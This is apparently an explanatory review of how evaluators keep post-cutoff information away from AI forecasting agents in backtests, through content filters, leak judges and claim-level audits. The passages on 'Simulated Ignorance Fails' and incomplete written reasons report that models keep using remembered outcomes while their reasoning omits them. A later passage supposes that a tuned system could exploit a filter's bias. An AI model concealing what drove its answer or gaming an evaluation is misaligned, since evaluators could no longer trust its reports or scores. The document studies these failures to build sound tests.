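The model gave the same grade as the humans on 76.1% of the pages, or 102 of 134. This treats 0 and 1 as a single grade, since neither kind of page would help a forecaster. Exact agreement is a crude measure for a scale, because it penalises a 3 in place of a 4 as heavily as a 0 in place of a 4. The team therefore also calculated a quadratic weighted kappa, which takes account of the distance between grades:

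κ = 1 − Σ(*i* − *j*)²*O*ᵢⱼ / Σ(*i* − *j*)²*E*ᵢⱼ

Here *O*ᵢⱼ is the number of pages with human grade *i* and model grade *j*. *E*ᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance if the humans and the model had used each grade as often as they did, but independently of each other. Confusing a 3 with a 4 adds 1 to the sum, and confusing a 0 with a 4 adds 16. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.85, so the squared disagreement was 15% of what chance would produce, and most of the errors must have been between neighbouring grades.

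For pages that reveal the answer, the team reported an F1 score of 0.82. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's 4s that the humans also graded 4) and recall (the share of the humans' 4s that the model also graded 4), so it is high only if both are high. For example, if the humans gave 28 pages a 4, and the model gave a 4 to 23 of those and to 5 others, precision, recall and F1 would all be 23/28, or about 0.82.

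These results are good for a task with so many borderline cases, but they probably overstate the model's performance a little. The team checked its instructions against the same pages while revising them, so agreement on new pages could be lower. The two people also graded different pages, so the team could not measure how often humans agree before they discuss a case. That measure would show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the scale itself.

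The mix of pages also affects how often a grade of 4 is wrong. At least 19 of the 134 pages had a grade of 4, a far higher share than a typical search returns. Suppose 2 of every 100 retrieved pages reveal the answer, and the model gives both a 4 but also gives a 4 to one of the other 98. A third of its 4s would be wrong, even though it misgraded only one page in a hundred.

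## How a classifier screens search results before the forecaster reads them

After an evaluator chooses a rule for what counts as a leak, the harness applies it to every search result before the forecaster reads any of them. The harness is the software that runs the forecaster, carries out its searches and returns the results. It sends each result to a second language model, the content filter, and withholds any result the filter rejects.

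### From the query to the forecaster's context

The loop below simplifies the procedure that Ma and colleagues published for their OracleProto framework and applies it to the bridge question. The "context" is all the text available to the forecaster when it writes its next query or its answer.

```
cutoff  = 2 March 2026
context = instructions + question

repeat until the forecaster answers or runs out of steps:
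    query   = forecaster(context)
    results = search(query, end_date = cutoff)     # date filter
    kept    = empty list
    for each result in results:
        verdict, reason = filter(result, cutoff)   # content filter
        save query, result, verdict and reason in the log
        if verdict is "keep":
            add result to kept
    context = context + query + kept
```

Suppose the forecaster writes the query "when will the bridge reopen". The harness attaches the cutoff date and sends both to the search engine, which returns five results. One is a local newspaper article with a July caption. For that article, the filter returns "drop" with the reason "caption reports a reopening on 19 June". The harness logs the verdict, puts the results that passed in the forecaster's context, and lets the forecaster search again or answer.

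In OracleProto, the forecaster can't change the cutoff date because its search tool accepts only a query, and the harness supplies the date separately. Many commercial models also have built-in web search, which would bypass the filter, so the harness blocks any request that would turn it on. Ma and colleagues admit that such checks cannot rule out a hidden cache or search step on the provider's servers.

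The filter records its reasons in a log that the forecaster cannot see. A reason such as "caption reports a reopening on 19 June" would reveal the answer just as the caption would. The evaluator can also use the log to check the filter's work later. OracleProto stores the verdicts in order, along with a digital fingerprint of the filter's instructions, so another team can confirm that it is using the same wording.

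A search counts toward the forecaster's limit even if the filter removes all its results. OracleProto allows four searches of five results each. On a question about the 2026 Hugo Award nominees for Best Series, one forecaster used all four searches to look for the list of nominees. The filter kept one result from the first search, two from the second, none from the third and one from the fourth. The harness treats an empty list of results as valid and records it differently from a failed search.

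### Why the forecaster does not screen its own results

Screening results is more complicated than showing the forecaster all of them and telling it to ignore anything from after 2 March, but research on a similar instruction suggests that the simpler method would be unreliable. To reuse questions whose outcomes a model may have learned in training, some evaluators have tried telling the model to answer as if it did not know the outcomes.

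Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested nine models on about 470 resolved questions from Metaculus. Some of the questions had resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and the rest after the latest. The models scored better on the older questions, whose answers they could have learned. An instruction to use only knowledge from before 2023 would have removed this advantage if it had worked, but 52% of the advantage remained.

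To check whether the newer questions were harder, Li and colleagues compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, a period that DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered and GPT-5.1's did not. DeepSeek's Brier score was 0.136 and GPT-5.1's was 0.204. GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that neither model could have learned about, at 0.21 against 0.23, so a difference in general ability does not explain DeepSeek's better score on the 2024 questions.

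Models trained to reason at length before answering were worse at simulating ignorance of later events. Nearly 99% of their written reasoning did not mention those events, yet they kept a larger advantage on the older questions than the other models did.

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *ExAnte* that the effect of such instructions varies widely between models. In one task, they told models to assume the date was 1 September 2022 and asked for Meta's share price a year later. They counted an answer within 3% of the true price as a leak if the model could recall the price when asked directly. When given only the assumed date, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each leaked about 87% of the time. An explicit instruction not to use later information cut this to 7% for GPT-4o but only to 44% for Claude. When the team instead asked Claude to check its answer and try again if it found a leak,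 the rate was 26%.

GPT-4o's low rate overstates its success. Under the explicit instruction, the average gap between its answers and professional analysts' forecasts rose from $72 to $491, so at least some of those answers were no longer sensible predictions. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, though Li and colleagues found the same weakness in GPT-5.1.

Both studies concern parametric knowledge. Neither asked a model to disregard a leaked article it had been given. That might be easier, since the model could see the date beside the offending sentence. But the evaluator could not confirm that the sentence had no influence on the forecast, a check that is unnecessary if the harness withholds the sentence.

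A separate filter also applies the same rule to every forecaster in a comparison. If each model screened its own results, the one that followed the screening instruction most closely would get the least help from leaked information and might rank last.

The two studies also give some reason to doubt OracleProto's filter, because it too has to disregard what it learned in training, and models often fail to follow that kind of instruction. The filter makes no forecasts, so an evaluator may well choose a model trained after the events in question. That model might recognise that a prediction came true and drop it for that reason.

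### Three filter designs

OracleProto, Agentic Time Machine and the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF) are the three published systems with detailed descriptions of their filters. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* tests the BLF agent.

| | OracleProto | BLF | Agentic Time Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter model | Qwen 3.6 Flash or Qwen 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | Kimi-K2.5 for snippets, GPT-5.2 for pages |
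| Question and answer shown to the filter | Neither | Neither | Both |
| Items per request | One result | A numbered list of results | Up to ten snippets, or one page |
| Effect of a "drop" | Removes the whole result, with its title and address | Removes the whole result | Removes the snippet, or blocks the page |
| No valid verdict | Retries, then drops the result | Keeps the result | No stated rule |

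The OracleProto filter receives each result's publication date, while BLF removes the search engine's age labels so that its filter has to judge by the text. A date helps the filter interpret phrases such as "next Tuesday", but if the page was edited later, the date makes the new text look old. BLF's instructions tell the filter that pages often change after publication.

#### When the filter gives no verdict

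A language model's reply is sometimes garbled, incomplete or missing. OracleProto then tries again and removes the search result if it still has no valid verdict, which engineers call "failing closed". BLF fails open, because its harness keeps each result unless the word "DROP" appears beside the result's number. Changing `if verdict is "keep"` to `if verdict is not "drop"` in the pseudocode would make it fail open too.

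If the reply from BLF's filter broke off after the sixth of ten results, the last four would reach the forecaster unscreened. They would still have passed a date check, but so would the bridge article. Failing open therefore risks leaks whenever the filter malfunctions, though the forecaster would lose evidence if the filter failed closed.

Dropping the results that a filter refuses to judge can remove very little evidence. In a side experiment with four forecasters, Ma and colleagues screened 61,281 search results, counting repeats, and the filter's provider refused to judge 15 of them under its content policy. The harness dropped those 15, or about one in 4,000. Refusals probably cluster on sensitive subjects, so a question about a war could lose more evidence than average.

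A long outage is more serious because a filter that fails closed would remove every result and make every forecaster look uninformed. OracleProto's harness can mark such a run as incomplete, so the evaluator doesn't mistake it for one in which the filter judged every result unsafe.

#### The provider's summary

A search provider's written summary of the results can draw on a page that the filter has removed. When OracleProto's filter drops every result, the harness also deletes the summary, because the forecaster might learn the outcome from it, such as that a bridge had reopened.

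Ma and colleagues describe deleting the summary only for the case in which no result survives the filter. If the filter drops four results and keeps one, a summary written from all five could still contain post-cutoff information from the dropped results. It is safer to delete the summary whenever the filter drops any result, or never to request one.

#### Defences around the BLF filter

BLF surrounds its filter with three other defences. Brave's date filter runs first.

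The third layer limits the tools that BLF uses to fetch data. One tool returns share prices only up to the cutoff date. Another, used for a question about chess ratings, fetches the version of Wikipedia's rankings page that existed on that date. According to the paper, limiting the dates of observations does not restore the original values of figures that a source has since revised.

BLF's fourth layer blocks the addresses of pages that will settle a forecasting question, both in search results and in its tool for opening a page directly. Questions often contain a link to such a page, which shows the outcome after the event. One example is a prediction market's page on whether Ding Liren would remain world chess champion.

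This last defence matters because BLF runs its content filter only on web searches, and no date filter can apply to a page that the forecaster requests by address. In one published run, the forecaster was asked whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, and it opened a WorldAtlas page directly. The page apparently did not settle the question, since the final forecast was 28%, but a live copy of the site could easily have revealed the answer. A list of blocked addresses works only for pages that the evaluator thought of in advance.

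### Why a clean snippet does not clear the page

A filter that reads only snippets can keep an article for one query and drop it for another, because the snippet depends on the query. A search for "bridge repair bill" may return a sentence about the city's budget, which the filter will rightly keep, while a search for "bridge reopen" may return the July caption, which the filter will drop. After the first search, a forecaster that can open pages could still find the caption in the article.

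*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* screens search results twice. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5 screens the titles and snippets after each search. If the forecaster then opens a page, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 screens the page's text. That text may contain a date missing from the snippet, so the second screening can reject a page that looked harmless in the search results.

In one published example, the forecaster had to predict the highest price of Apple's shares on 23 January 2026. The first filter removed four of ten search results, and none of the remaining six gave a price for that day. The forecaster then requested three pages of share prices, and the second filter blocked two of them. The third page passed because its table stopped at 22 January, when the high was $251.00. The forecaster used that figure to forecast $250.92, and the actual high was $249.41.

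The second filter reads only about the first 12,000 characters of a page, or roughly 2,000 words of English. If the forecaster's tool can read past that point, the forecaster can see text that the filter hasn't screened. Timelines, live blogs and comment sections are often much longer, and some put the newest entries at the bottom.

BLF shows the forecaster the snippets that passed screening, saves the fuller text in files, and uses another model, Gemini 3 Flash, to summarise the files that the forecaster picks. The summariser's instructions include the question but not the cutoff date. Its task is to give the facts most relevant to the outcome, so it would probably have selected the caption if one of those files had contained it.

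OracleProto avoids the problem by giving the forecaster no tool for opening pages. This is safe but unrealistic, since a person researching the bridge would read the engineers' full estimate and not just an extract. Wang and colleagues take a middle approach, screening a fetched page and showing the forecaster an excerpt from it. Whatever the design, the filter should read the same copy of the text that the forecaster will read, because a page downloaded again after screening may be different.

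A snippet can contain post-cutoff information even when the page does not, because the two may come from different copies of the page. *Agentic Time Machine* therefore tells its snippet filter to drop an answer that appears only in the snippet.

### What the filter costs

A harness that screens results one by one makes far more requests to the filter than to the forecaster. Ma and colleagues' records for one accounting period list 333,009 filter requests and 84,188 forecasting requests, or about four to one. Filtering still cost less when the team recalculated both at public prices per token. It came to about $114 (about 0.03 cents per request), compared with about $775 for forecasting (about 0.9 cents per request). The filter uses a small model that reads one result and writes a short verdict, whereas many of the forecasters are expensive models that reread a growing context at each step.

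With a cheap forecaster, screening can cost more than the forecasts. Three runs of OracleProto's 300 questions cost $194 with Claude Opus 4.6 but only $1.47 with GPT-OSS 120B at its default setting. GPT-OSS made an average of 3.7 searches per question. At the study's average cost per filter request, screening those results would cost about $5, more than three times as much as the forecasts. Search fees are extra for both models.

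Putting several results into one request, as BLF does, avoids repeating the instructions for each one. The model still has to process all the results, so the saving is modest when they are long. Batching also lets one bad reply affect ten results instead of one.

*Agentic Time Machine* uses the faster and cheaper Kimi-K2.5 to screen snippets, because its forecasters search more often than they open pages. It uses GPT-5.2 for full pages, which are harder to read, and screens each one only when a forecaster opens it. BLF uses Gemini 3 Flash, which costs a quarter as much per token as Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model behind its main forecasts. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* acknowledges that a stronger filter would probably make fewer mistakes, but rules it out because of cost.

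### Whether to show the filter the answer

The three systems differ most in how much information they give the filter. OracleProto and BLF use blind filters, which receive neither the question nor the answer. Agentic Time Machine gives its filter both, because some leaks are hard to recognise without them.

One of its examples is a question from 17 January 2026 about a football match between Coventry and Leicester. The search returned a snippet titled "Coventry 2-1 Leicester". The two clubs have met many times, so the score alone does not show which match it belongs to. A filter without the answer would have no reliable way to tell, but a filter given the answer can drop the snippet because the score matches.

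Ma and colleagues object that such a filter can also remove legitimate evidence, as happened with *Variety*'s prediction about *Bugonia*. The damage is systematic. Suppose that, of ten articles from before the cutoff, six predict that the bridge will miss the deadline and four predict that it will reopen in time. Suppose also that the filter mistakes half of the correct predictions for leaks.

| | Articles predicting a late reopening | Articles predicting a reopening in time |
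|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 6 | 4 |
| After filtering, if the bridge reopened in time | 6 | 2 |
| After filtering, if it reopened late | 3 | 4 |

Whichever way the question resolves, the filter shifts the evidence away from the correct answer. This will reduce the accuracy of forecasters that weigh the articles carefully but not of those that ignore them and rely on base rates, so the filter could change how forecasters rank as well as lower their scores.

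If the surviving articles tend to be wrong, a system tuned on such a backtest can raise its score by betting against them, a habit that would fail on live questions. Agentic Time Machine also returns a notice of restricted access when it blocks a page. If the page was a list of predictions, the notice is a hint that they were right. There is no published evidence that any forecaster has learned to exploit this, and scores under this filter closely followed live results, though the comparison covered only five methods.

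Giving the filter the answer probably does more harm on some types of question than on others. The Nikkei share index closed at 53,846.87 on 23 January 2026. Almost nobody would have published that exact figure in advance, so a page that contains it is almost certainly a leak, and a filter that looks for it will rarely remove legitimate evidence. But on a yes-or-no question, every prediction matches one of the two possible answers, so a filter that has the answer can easily misclassify a confident forecast as a report of the outcome.

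Even for exact figures, a filter that removes the correct number can let incorrect ones through. On the Nikkei question, the filter in *Agentic Time Machine* blocked the pages that gave the answer but let through an undated LinkedIn post with another day's close, 54,110.5. In one run, the forecaster submitted that figure as its answer.

A blind filter's verdict depends only on the search result and the cutoff date, so an evaluator can also reuse it for any question with the same cutoff, as long as the text has not changed. A filter that is given the answer has to be run again on the same result for each question.

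An evaluator could also show the filter the question but not the answer, which none of the three systems does. The filter could then match the midsummer snippet to the bridge in question. For yes-or-no questions, this is the better default, because the filter's mistakes are less likely to depend on how the question resolved, unless the filter model learned the outcome in training. Once the forecast is finished, the evaluator can still use the answer to look for disguised leaks without affecting what the forecaster reads.

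## Checking for leaks after the forecast is made

A content filter's log records which search results reached the forecaster, but not which of them affected the forecast. Suppose the bridge article gets past the filter with its July caption. One forecaster may overlook the caption, cite the engineers' estimate and answer 30%. Another may write "since the bridge reopened on 19 June" and answer 98%. The evaluator has to read the forecasts to find out which one used the leak. The written reasoning may also reveal facts that the model learned in training, which never pass through the filter.

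The simplest check is to search the answers for names that first appeared after the cutoff. *ForeSci* (2026), which tests AI systems on judgments about the future of AI research, did this with 5,000 answers from two commercial models because the models' training cutoffs are known mainly from their developers' statements. The check can miss leaks, however, because a model that knows which method will succeed can recommend it without naming anything new.

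*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* describes a broader audit, in which Grok 4.1 Fast reviews the saved search results and opened pages. The audit also scans the forecaster's written reasoning for events the forecaster could not have known about. The paper acknowledges that finding no such events doesn't rule out knowledge from training.

### The AIA Forecaster's judge

Bridgewater AIA Labs, part of the investment firm Bridgewater, built a language-model judge to look for post-cutoff information in its AIA Forecaster's runs. For each search query, the team collects the returned snippets and any passages the forecaster cited. The judge returns a yes-or-no flag with a short explanation.

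The published instructions also give the judge the question, the cutoff and resolution dates, and the forecaster's reasoning and probability. They tell the judge to look for statements of the outcome, past-tense descriptions of events after the cutoff, and news that could only have appeared after the question resolved. The judge can run its own searches to check a suspicious statement.

Ma and colleagues write that this judge sees the question's resolution, and its instructions do include a line giving the correct answer. They add that the team removes flagged responses afterwards, but *AIA Forecaster* describes doing this only as a robustness test, not to produce its main results.

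The judge is told that the forecaster has made "a very confident prediction that turned out to be correct". This wording suits leaks that give away the answer, but it fits less well when a leak moves a forecast from 30% to 60%, or when an undated post with the wrong day's share price leads the forecaster to a wrong answer. The report doesn't specify whether the judge received different wording for hesitant or incorrect forecasts.

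The team also examined search responses by hand and traced most leaks to pages with live data feeds or frequent revisions. In one case, they asked a search provider about shares in the fashion company Tapestry, with a cutoff of 21 July 2024. The provider returned the price on 23 July 2025, about $108.72, and inferred that the price a year earlier was "likely lower". The figure came from a live widget on the financial website TipRanks.

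With the same cutoff, a query about the chess player Arjun Erigaisi returned text from an up-to-date Wikipedia page. It said he had passed a rating of 2800 in December 2024 and finished tenth in a 2025 tournament. The team excluded ten web addresses that often leaked later information: four Wikipedia pages about chess, four weather records and two pages about shares.

The check also exposed a misleading result. On 1,610 forecasts for prediction-market questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.1076, better than Claude Sonnet 4's 0.1195 and the market's own 0.1106. But the team found that 17.09% of the model's news queries had leaked later information, affecting 57% of the benchmark, and called the score "a mirage". It is unclear from the report whether the 17.09% includes false alarms, which were common.

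### How many leaks the judge found

To validate the judge, the team examined 502 search traces by hand.

| | Flagged by the judge | Passed by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | 16 | 9 |
| Clean | 65 | 412 |

Only 16 of the judge's 81 flags were correct, so if an evaluator removed every flagged trace, about 80% of those removed would be clean. The judge also missed nine of the 25 leaks, for a recall of 64% in this sample, although the report describes it as a high-recall detector with a low false negative rate. Only 2% of the traces it passed were leaks, but leaks were rare overall.

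The judge's recall on ordinary search responses was probably lower. It flagged 236 of 4,411 responses (5.35%), but flagged traces made up 16% of the validation sample. A random sample would almost never contain so many, so the team probably included extra flagged traces on purpose. This is a sensible way to measure how often flags are correct, but it overstates recall because it adds leaks the judge caught without adding any it missed.

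The same problem affects the report's estimate that about 1.65% of search results contained later information. The team first estimated that 47 of the 236 flags were real leaks. It then used the judge's 64% recall on the sample to estimate that the judge had missed another 26, for a total of 73 leaks in 4,411 results.

Nine of the 421 passed traces (2.1%) contained leaks. At that rate, the judge would have missed about 89 leaks in the 4,175 responses it passed, not 26. The total would then be about 136, or 3.1% of all responses, and the judge's recall would be about 34%. Nine missed leaks is a small sample to extrapolate from, but if the team did oversample flagged traces, 1.65% is too low.

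### The robustness test

The team then tested whether leaks had improved the AIA Forecaster's score on ForecastBench questions. It recalculated the score without the flagged questions, and again with flagged forecasts set to 50% to represent having no information.

| | Brier score |
|---|---|
| All forecasts | 0.1159 |
| Flagged questions removed | 0.1161 |
| Flagged forecasts set to 50% | 0.1166 |

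The report's text applies the 50% rule in the last row only to questions with five or more flags, but the table's caption applies it to every flagged question. The small change in score fits the text better. In the 498-question version of ForecastBench, replacing two or three forecasts of average accuracy with 50% would raise the score by about 0.0007, so the test may have changed very few forecasts.

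*AIA Forecaster* concludes that later information did not materially affect performance. Its results support only the narrower conclusion that the leaks the judge flagged had little effect on the average score. They don't show how much the leaks that the judge missed affected the score, because the forecasts affected by those leaks remain in all three rows. If missed leaks affected 5% of the questions and improved the Brier score on each by 0.10, the forecaster would have scored 0.1209 without them instead of 0.1159, but the robustness test would not show the difference.

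The report's live forecasts avoid this problem, because nobody knew the outcomes yet. On 64 prediction markets that closed in August 2025, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.1002 and the market prices 0.1111. The sample is too small to show which was better, but the result is some evidence that the system can forecast well without leaks.

### Weighing each claim

The judge's flag is the same whether a leak decided the forecast or appeared only in a passing remark. Zhang and colleagues try to measure the difference by splitting the forecaster's written reasoning into single factual claims and using the dating procedure described earlier to decide which are leaks. The type of claim alone is enough to decide this for 30–50% of the claims.

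Each claim then gets a weight, called its Shapley value, that reflects how much it moved the forecast. Lloyd Shapley introduced this method in 1953 to divide a group's gains fairly among its members, which here are the claims. The model that made the original forecast repeats it with different subsets of the claims, and the change when a claim is added shows how much it contributed.

The contribution depends on which claims the model already has, so the Shapley value is an average over every possible order. Suppose a forecast about the bridge rests on three claims:

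- Engineers expect repairs to last into July.
- The mayor promised to finish by mid-June.
- The bridge reopened on 19 June.

Suppose also that the model would answer 40% with none of these claims and 95% with all three. The table shows the forecast as the model receives the claims in each possible order, and how many percentage points each claim adds.

| Order | Forecast (%) | Engineers | Mayor | Reopening |
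|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers, mayor, reopening | 40 → 20 → 30 → 95 | −20 | +10 | +65 |
| Engineers, reopening, mayor | 40 → 20 → 94 → 95 | −20 | +1 | +74 |
| Mayor, engineers, reopening | 40 → 50 → 30 → 95 | −20 | +10 | +65 |
| Mayor, reopening, engineers | 40 → 50 → 97 → 95 | −2 | +10 | +47 |
| Reopening, engineers, mayor | 40 → 96 → 94 → 95 | −2 | +1 | +56 |
| Reopening, mayor, engineers | 40 → 96 → 97 → 95 | −2 | +1 | +56 |
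| Average (Shapley value) | | −11 | +5.5 | +60.5 |

The three values add up to 55 points, which is the whole change from 40% to 95%. Zhang and colleagues then calculate the share of the total weight that belongs to leaked claims:

leaked share = Σ|φᵢ|ℓᵢ / Σ|φᵢ|

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of claim *i*, and ℓᵢ is 1 if the claim is a leak and 0 otherwise. The absolute values stop evidence for and against the outcome from cancelling out. Only the claim about the reopening is a leak, so the leaked share is 60.5 / (11 + 5.5 + 60.5), or about 79%, compared with 33% if every claim counted equally.

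Weighting can also lower the figure. In the forecast about whether Elon Musk would face sanctions for his Tesla tweet, four of the seven claims (57%) were leaks, but they had only 46% of the weight. More often, leaks were concentrated among the most influential claims. When a model with date-filtered search estimated the salaries in 137 basketball contracts, the most influential claim was a leak 75% of the time, and an average of 52% of the five most influential claims were leaks.

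Checking a forecast with this method can take hundreds of times as many model calls as making it, because *n* claims have 2ⁿ possible subsets. With eight claims or fewer, the system tries every subset, up to 256. With more claims, it estimates the Shapley values from a sample of at most 1,200 subsets.

### What the control group showed

Zhang and colleagues used 827 ForecastBench questions as a control group to separate leaks in search results from knowledge gained in training. All the questions resolved after the three models' training cutoffs, so the models should not have learned the outcomes in training. The table gives the leaked share of decision weight for three of the methods tested.

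| | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search, cutoff stated in the instructions | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Date-filtered search | 16.7% | 17.0% | 18.5% |
| TimeSPEC | 3.7% | 2.7% | 4.2% |

Without search, the leaked share was almost zero, as it should be. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small remainder to invented claims dated after the cutoff. With date-filtered search, about a sixth of the decision weight came from claims classified as leaks, even though each forecast could use at most 3,000 characters (roughly 500 words) of retrieved text.

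The first row is evidence that false alarms are rare, but only for claims that the models wrote from memory. Search results contain newer and more obscure facts, which are harder to date, so the measure may mistake more of them for leaks. Treating a vague date as the latest day it could mean adds to this risk. Zhang and colleagues don't report a comparison with dates assigned by people, so it is unclear how much of the roughly 17% is due to dating errors.

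TimeSPEC, their own forecasting system, applies the same kind of check before it settles on a forecast. It works as follows:

1. A model searches with a date limit and drafts a forecast with reasons.
2. A supervisor, also a language model, dates each claim in the draft and rejects the leaks.
3. If there were any leaks, the model runs different searches and writes a new draft.
4. The supervisor checks the new draft.
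5. The model makes the final forecast using only the question and the approved claims.

TimeSPEC reduced the leaked share by about four fifths compared with date-filtered search alone. But its supervisor and the system that measured the leaked share use the same instructions for dating claims. If the supervisor misses a leak, the measurement is likely to miss it too, so the real reduction may be smaller.

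A prediction about basketball player Kevin Durant's 2019 contract shows how the supervisor's searches can help. The cutoff was 23 June, a week before he agreed to join the Brooklyn Nets for an average of $41.06 million a year. A model without search predicted $41.0 million and cited reports of the deal from "late June 2019". A supervisor that couldn't search accepted that date, but TimeSPEC's supervisor, which could search, blocked the contract details.

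TimeSPEC then predicted $29.5 million, which was 28% too low. Zhang and colleagues call this error honest because the forecast used only evidence from before the cutoff. However, one of the clean claims behind the $41.0 million forecast was that the league's maximum salary for a player of Durant's experience was about $39.9 million. A forecast of that amount would have been within 3% of the actual salary, so TimeSPEC could have avoided most of its error without the leaked information.

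### When the written reasons are incomplete

Checking a model's reasoning for leaks works best when the model writes down what influenced its forecast, which models often don't do. When Li and colleagues told models to ignore later events, the models rarely mentioned those events in their reasoning, but they still did better on questions whose answers they could have learned in training.

A forecaster could likewise read the July caption, answer 98%, and mention only the mayor's promise. No written claim would contain leaked information, so the leaked share would be zero. An evaluator could check for this by comparing the original forecast with one the model makes from its written claims alone. If the second forecast is only 45%, something the forecaster left out probably influenced the first. Zhang and colleagues already generate both forecasts but don't report this comparison.

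The comparison would not reliably detect knowledge from training, because the same model makes both forecasts. A model that remembers the outcome may answer 95% before it sees any claims. The claims then barely change the forecast, so the leaked share does little to explain why the model was so confident.

TimeSPEC's final step has a similar weakness. The model is told to use only the approved claims, but it still has everything it learned in training and may not be able to ignore that knowledge. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their system blocks leaked knowledge without removing it from the model.

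The dating step can also fail because it relies on web search. El Lahib and colleagues found that search results can have unreliable dates and later edits, and TimeSPEC uses the same search provider, Perplexity, to find evidence and to check its date. Suppose that in May the newspaper added "the new road deck is in place" to its February article about the bridge. The first search could return that sentence as evidence, and the second could return the same article, with its February date, as confirmation that the evidence is old enough. When Zhang and colleagues measure the leaked share, they search only if the forecaster's date is missing or implausible. If the forecaster had dated the new deck to February, they might never check that date.

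## The two kinds of filter error and what causes them

A second model can check the filter as well as the forecast if it reviews both the results the filter dropped and those it kept. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reports such a check on the BLF agent, for questions with a cutoff of 26 October 2025. Gemini 3 Flash screened 2,272 search results while the agent was forecasting, and Grok 4.1 Fast judged them all again afterwards.

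| Grok's verdict | Kept by the filter | Dropped by the filter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,354 | 577 | 1,931 |
| Leak | 21 | 320 | 341 |
| Total | 1,375 | 897 | 2,272 |

These counts give four rates:

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: the share of leaks that the filter dropped | 320 / 341 | 93.8% |
| False positive rate: the share of clean results that it dropped | 577 / 1,931 | 29.9% |
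| Precision: the share of dropped results that were leaks | 320 / 897 | 35.7% |
| Residual leakage rate: the share of kept results that were leaks | 21 / 1,375 | 1.5% |

Before filtering, 15.0% of the results were leaks, so the filter reduced the share of leaks about tenfold. The filter also removed 1.8 clean results for every leak it caught. The 21 missed leaks affected 14 of the 76 questions for which the agent searched the web. The paper's text gives the number of kept results as 1,377 instead of 1,375, which makes no difference to the rates.

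All these figures depend on Grok's verdicts, which nobody checked by hand. The rates for missed leaks are especially sensitive to its mistakes because there were only 21 missed leaks. If just 2% of the 1,354 kept results that Grok called clean were leaks, there would be 27 more missed leaks, recall would fall to 87%, and the residual leakage rate would rise to 3.5%.

The audit used a different company's model to make shared mistakes less likely, but both models might miss an event after the cutoff if a passage reports it without a date. According to their developers, Gemini's training data end in January 2025 and Grok's in May 2025, months before the cutoff, so neither model could recognise such an event from memory.

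*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* tests its two filters on a smaller sample of 150 search outputs and 150 opened pages, all from a single run. Each item was labelled without knowledge of the filter's decision. Ma and colleagues point out that the paper doesn't identify who did the labelling.

| | Search outputs | Opened pages |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks dropped | 24 | 41 |
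| Leaks kept | 2 | 0 |
| Clean items dropped | 4 | 14 |
| Clean items kept | 120 | 95 |
| Recall | 92.3% | 100% |
| Precision | 85.7% | 74.5% |
| False positive rate | 3.2% | 12.8% |

Recall is close to BLF's, but the false positive rates are much lower. These filters receive the question and its answer, which makes some harmless pages easier to recognise, and their rule allows previews and speculation from before the cutoff. The difference may also come from the labels, since BLF's false positive rate is overstated if Grok was too lenient when labelling the results that Gemini dropped.

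### Why filters drop clean results

Sometimes the filter model misapplies its instructions. BLF's filter is supposed to drop a result with a date after the cutoff if the text describes what happened on that date. The Dijon weather page only added a year to general information about the season, but Gemini dropped it anyway. Travel guides and event listings often add the coming year to their headings in the same way. (The Dijon page came from an earlier test, so it is not one of the 577.)

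The model can also get a simple date comparison wrong. On the question about the 2026 Hugo Award nominees, OracleProto's filter removed a page from September 2025 because it wrongly classified that date as later than the cutoff of 15 April 2026. The error may have occurred because September comes after April within a year, but Ma and colleagues don't explain it. The forecaster, GPT-OSS 120B, then named only one of the four correct series. The removed page was probably too old to list the nominees, but it might have helped show which series were eligible or popular.

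A model can also remove clean results, such as schedules and predictions, by correctly following instructions like OracleProto's rule, which excludes them. A more capable model would still remove these results, and might remove more of them by following the rule more exactly. The rule disproportionately removes text about the future, which is often what a forecaster most needs. BLF's narrower instructions target past-tense accounts of events due after the cutoff, such as "the climb was postponed", so an announcement of the planned climb can stay.

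Both filters remove whole results, so the forecaster loses the bridge article's report on repair costs along with its July caption. An audit would count this removal as correct because the article did contain a leak. The false positive rate therefore understates how much legitimate evidence the filters remove. Some of the 320 leaking results that BLF's filter caught probably contained useful older text too.

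Judging whole results also makes false alarms more likely for longer items. BLF asks Brave for extra snippets, so a result can contain several extracts. If the model had an independent 5% chance of mistaking each clean extract for a leak, it would wrongly drop about 26% of clean results with six extracts (1 − 0.95⁶). This may partly explain why the false positive rate in *Agentic Time Machine* is four times as high for pages as for search outputs, although a different model screens the pages.

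Content-policy refusals, by contrast, account for very few of the lost results.

### Why filters miss leaks

Leaks are easiest to miss when nothing in the text dates them. One forecaster found a figure in a LinkedIn post about the Nikkei and searched for that exact value to confirm it before submitting it, but the results quoted the same post again. The post had no date, so it isn't clear that it was a leak.

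A description of someone's status can also reveal an event without dating it. If a page calls the survivors' organisation Nihon Hidankyo a Nobel Peace Prize winner without saying when it won, a filter needs the date of the prize to recognise the leak. OracleProto's filter is not allowed to use the model's own knowledge, so it would have no reason to drop the page even if the model could supply the date.

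An evaluator could let the filter use its knowledge only to date events that the text presents as facts, but the model might then also drop predictions it knows came true. This would not help BLF, because its filter model was trained too early to know about the events.

An old date on new text can also cause a filter error. One question in *Agentic Time Machine* asked which film would be the latest number one on Box Office Mojo's weekly chart on 19 March 2026. The answer was *Hoppers*. The filter kept a search result with a publication date of 17 April 2019, even though its snippet was headed "Box Office - March 13-15, 2026" and listed *Hoppers* first.

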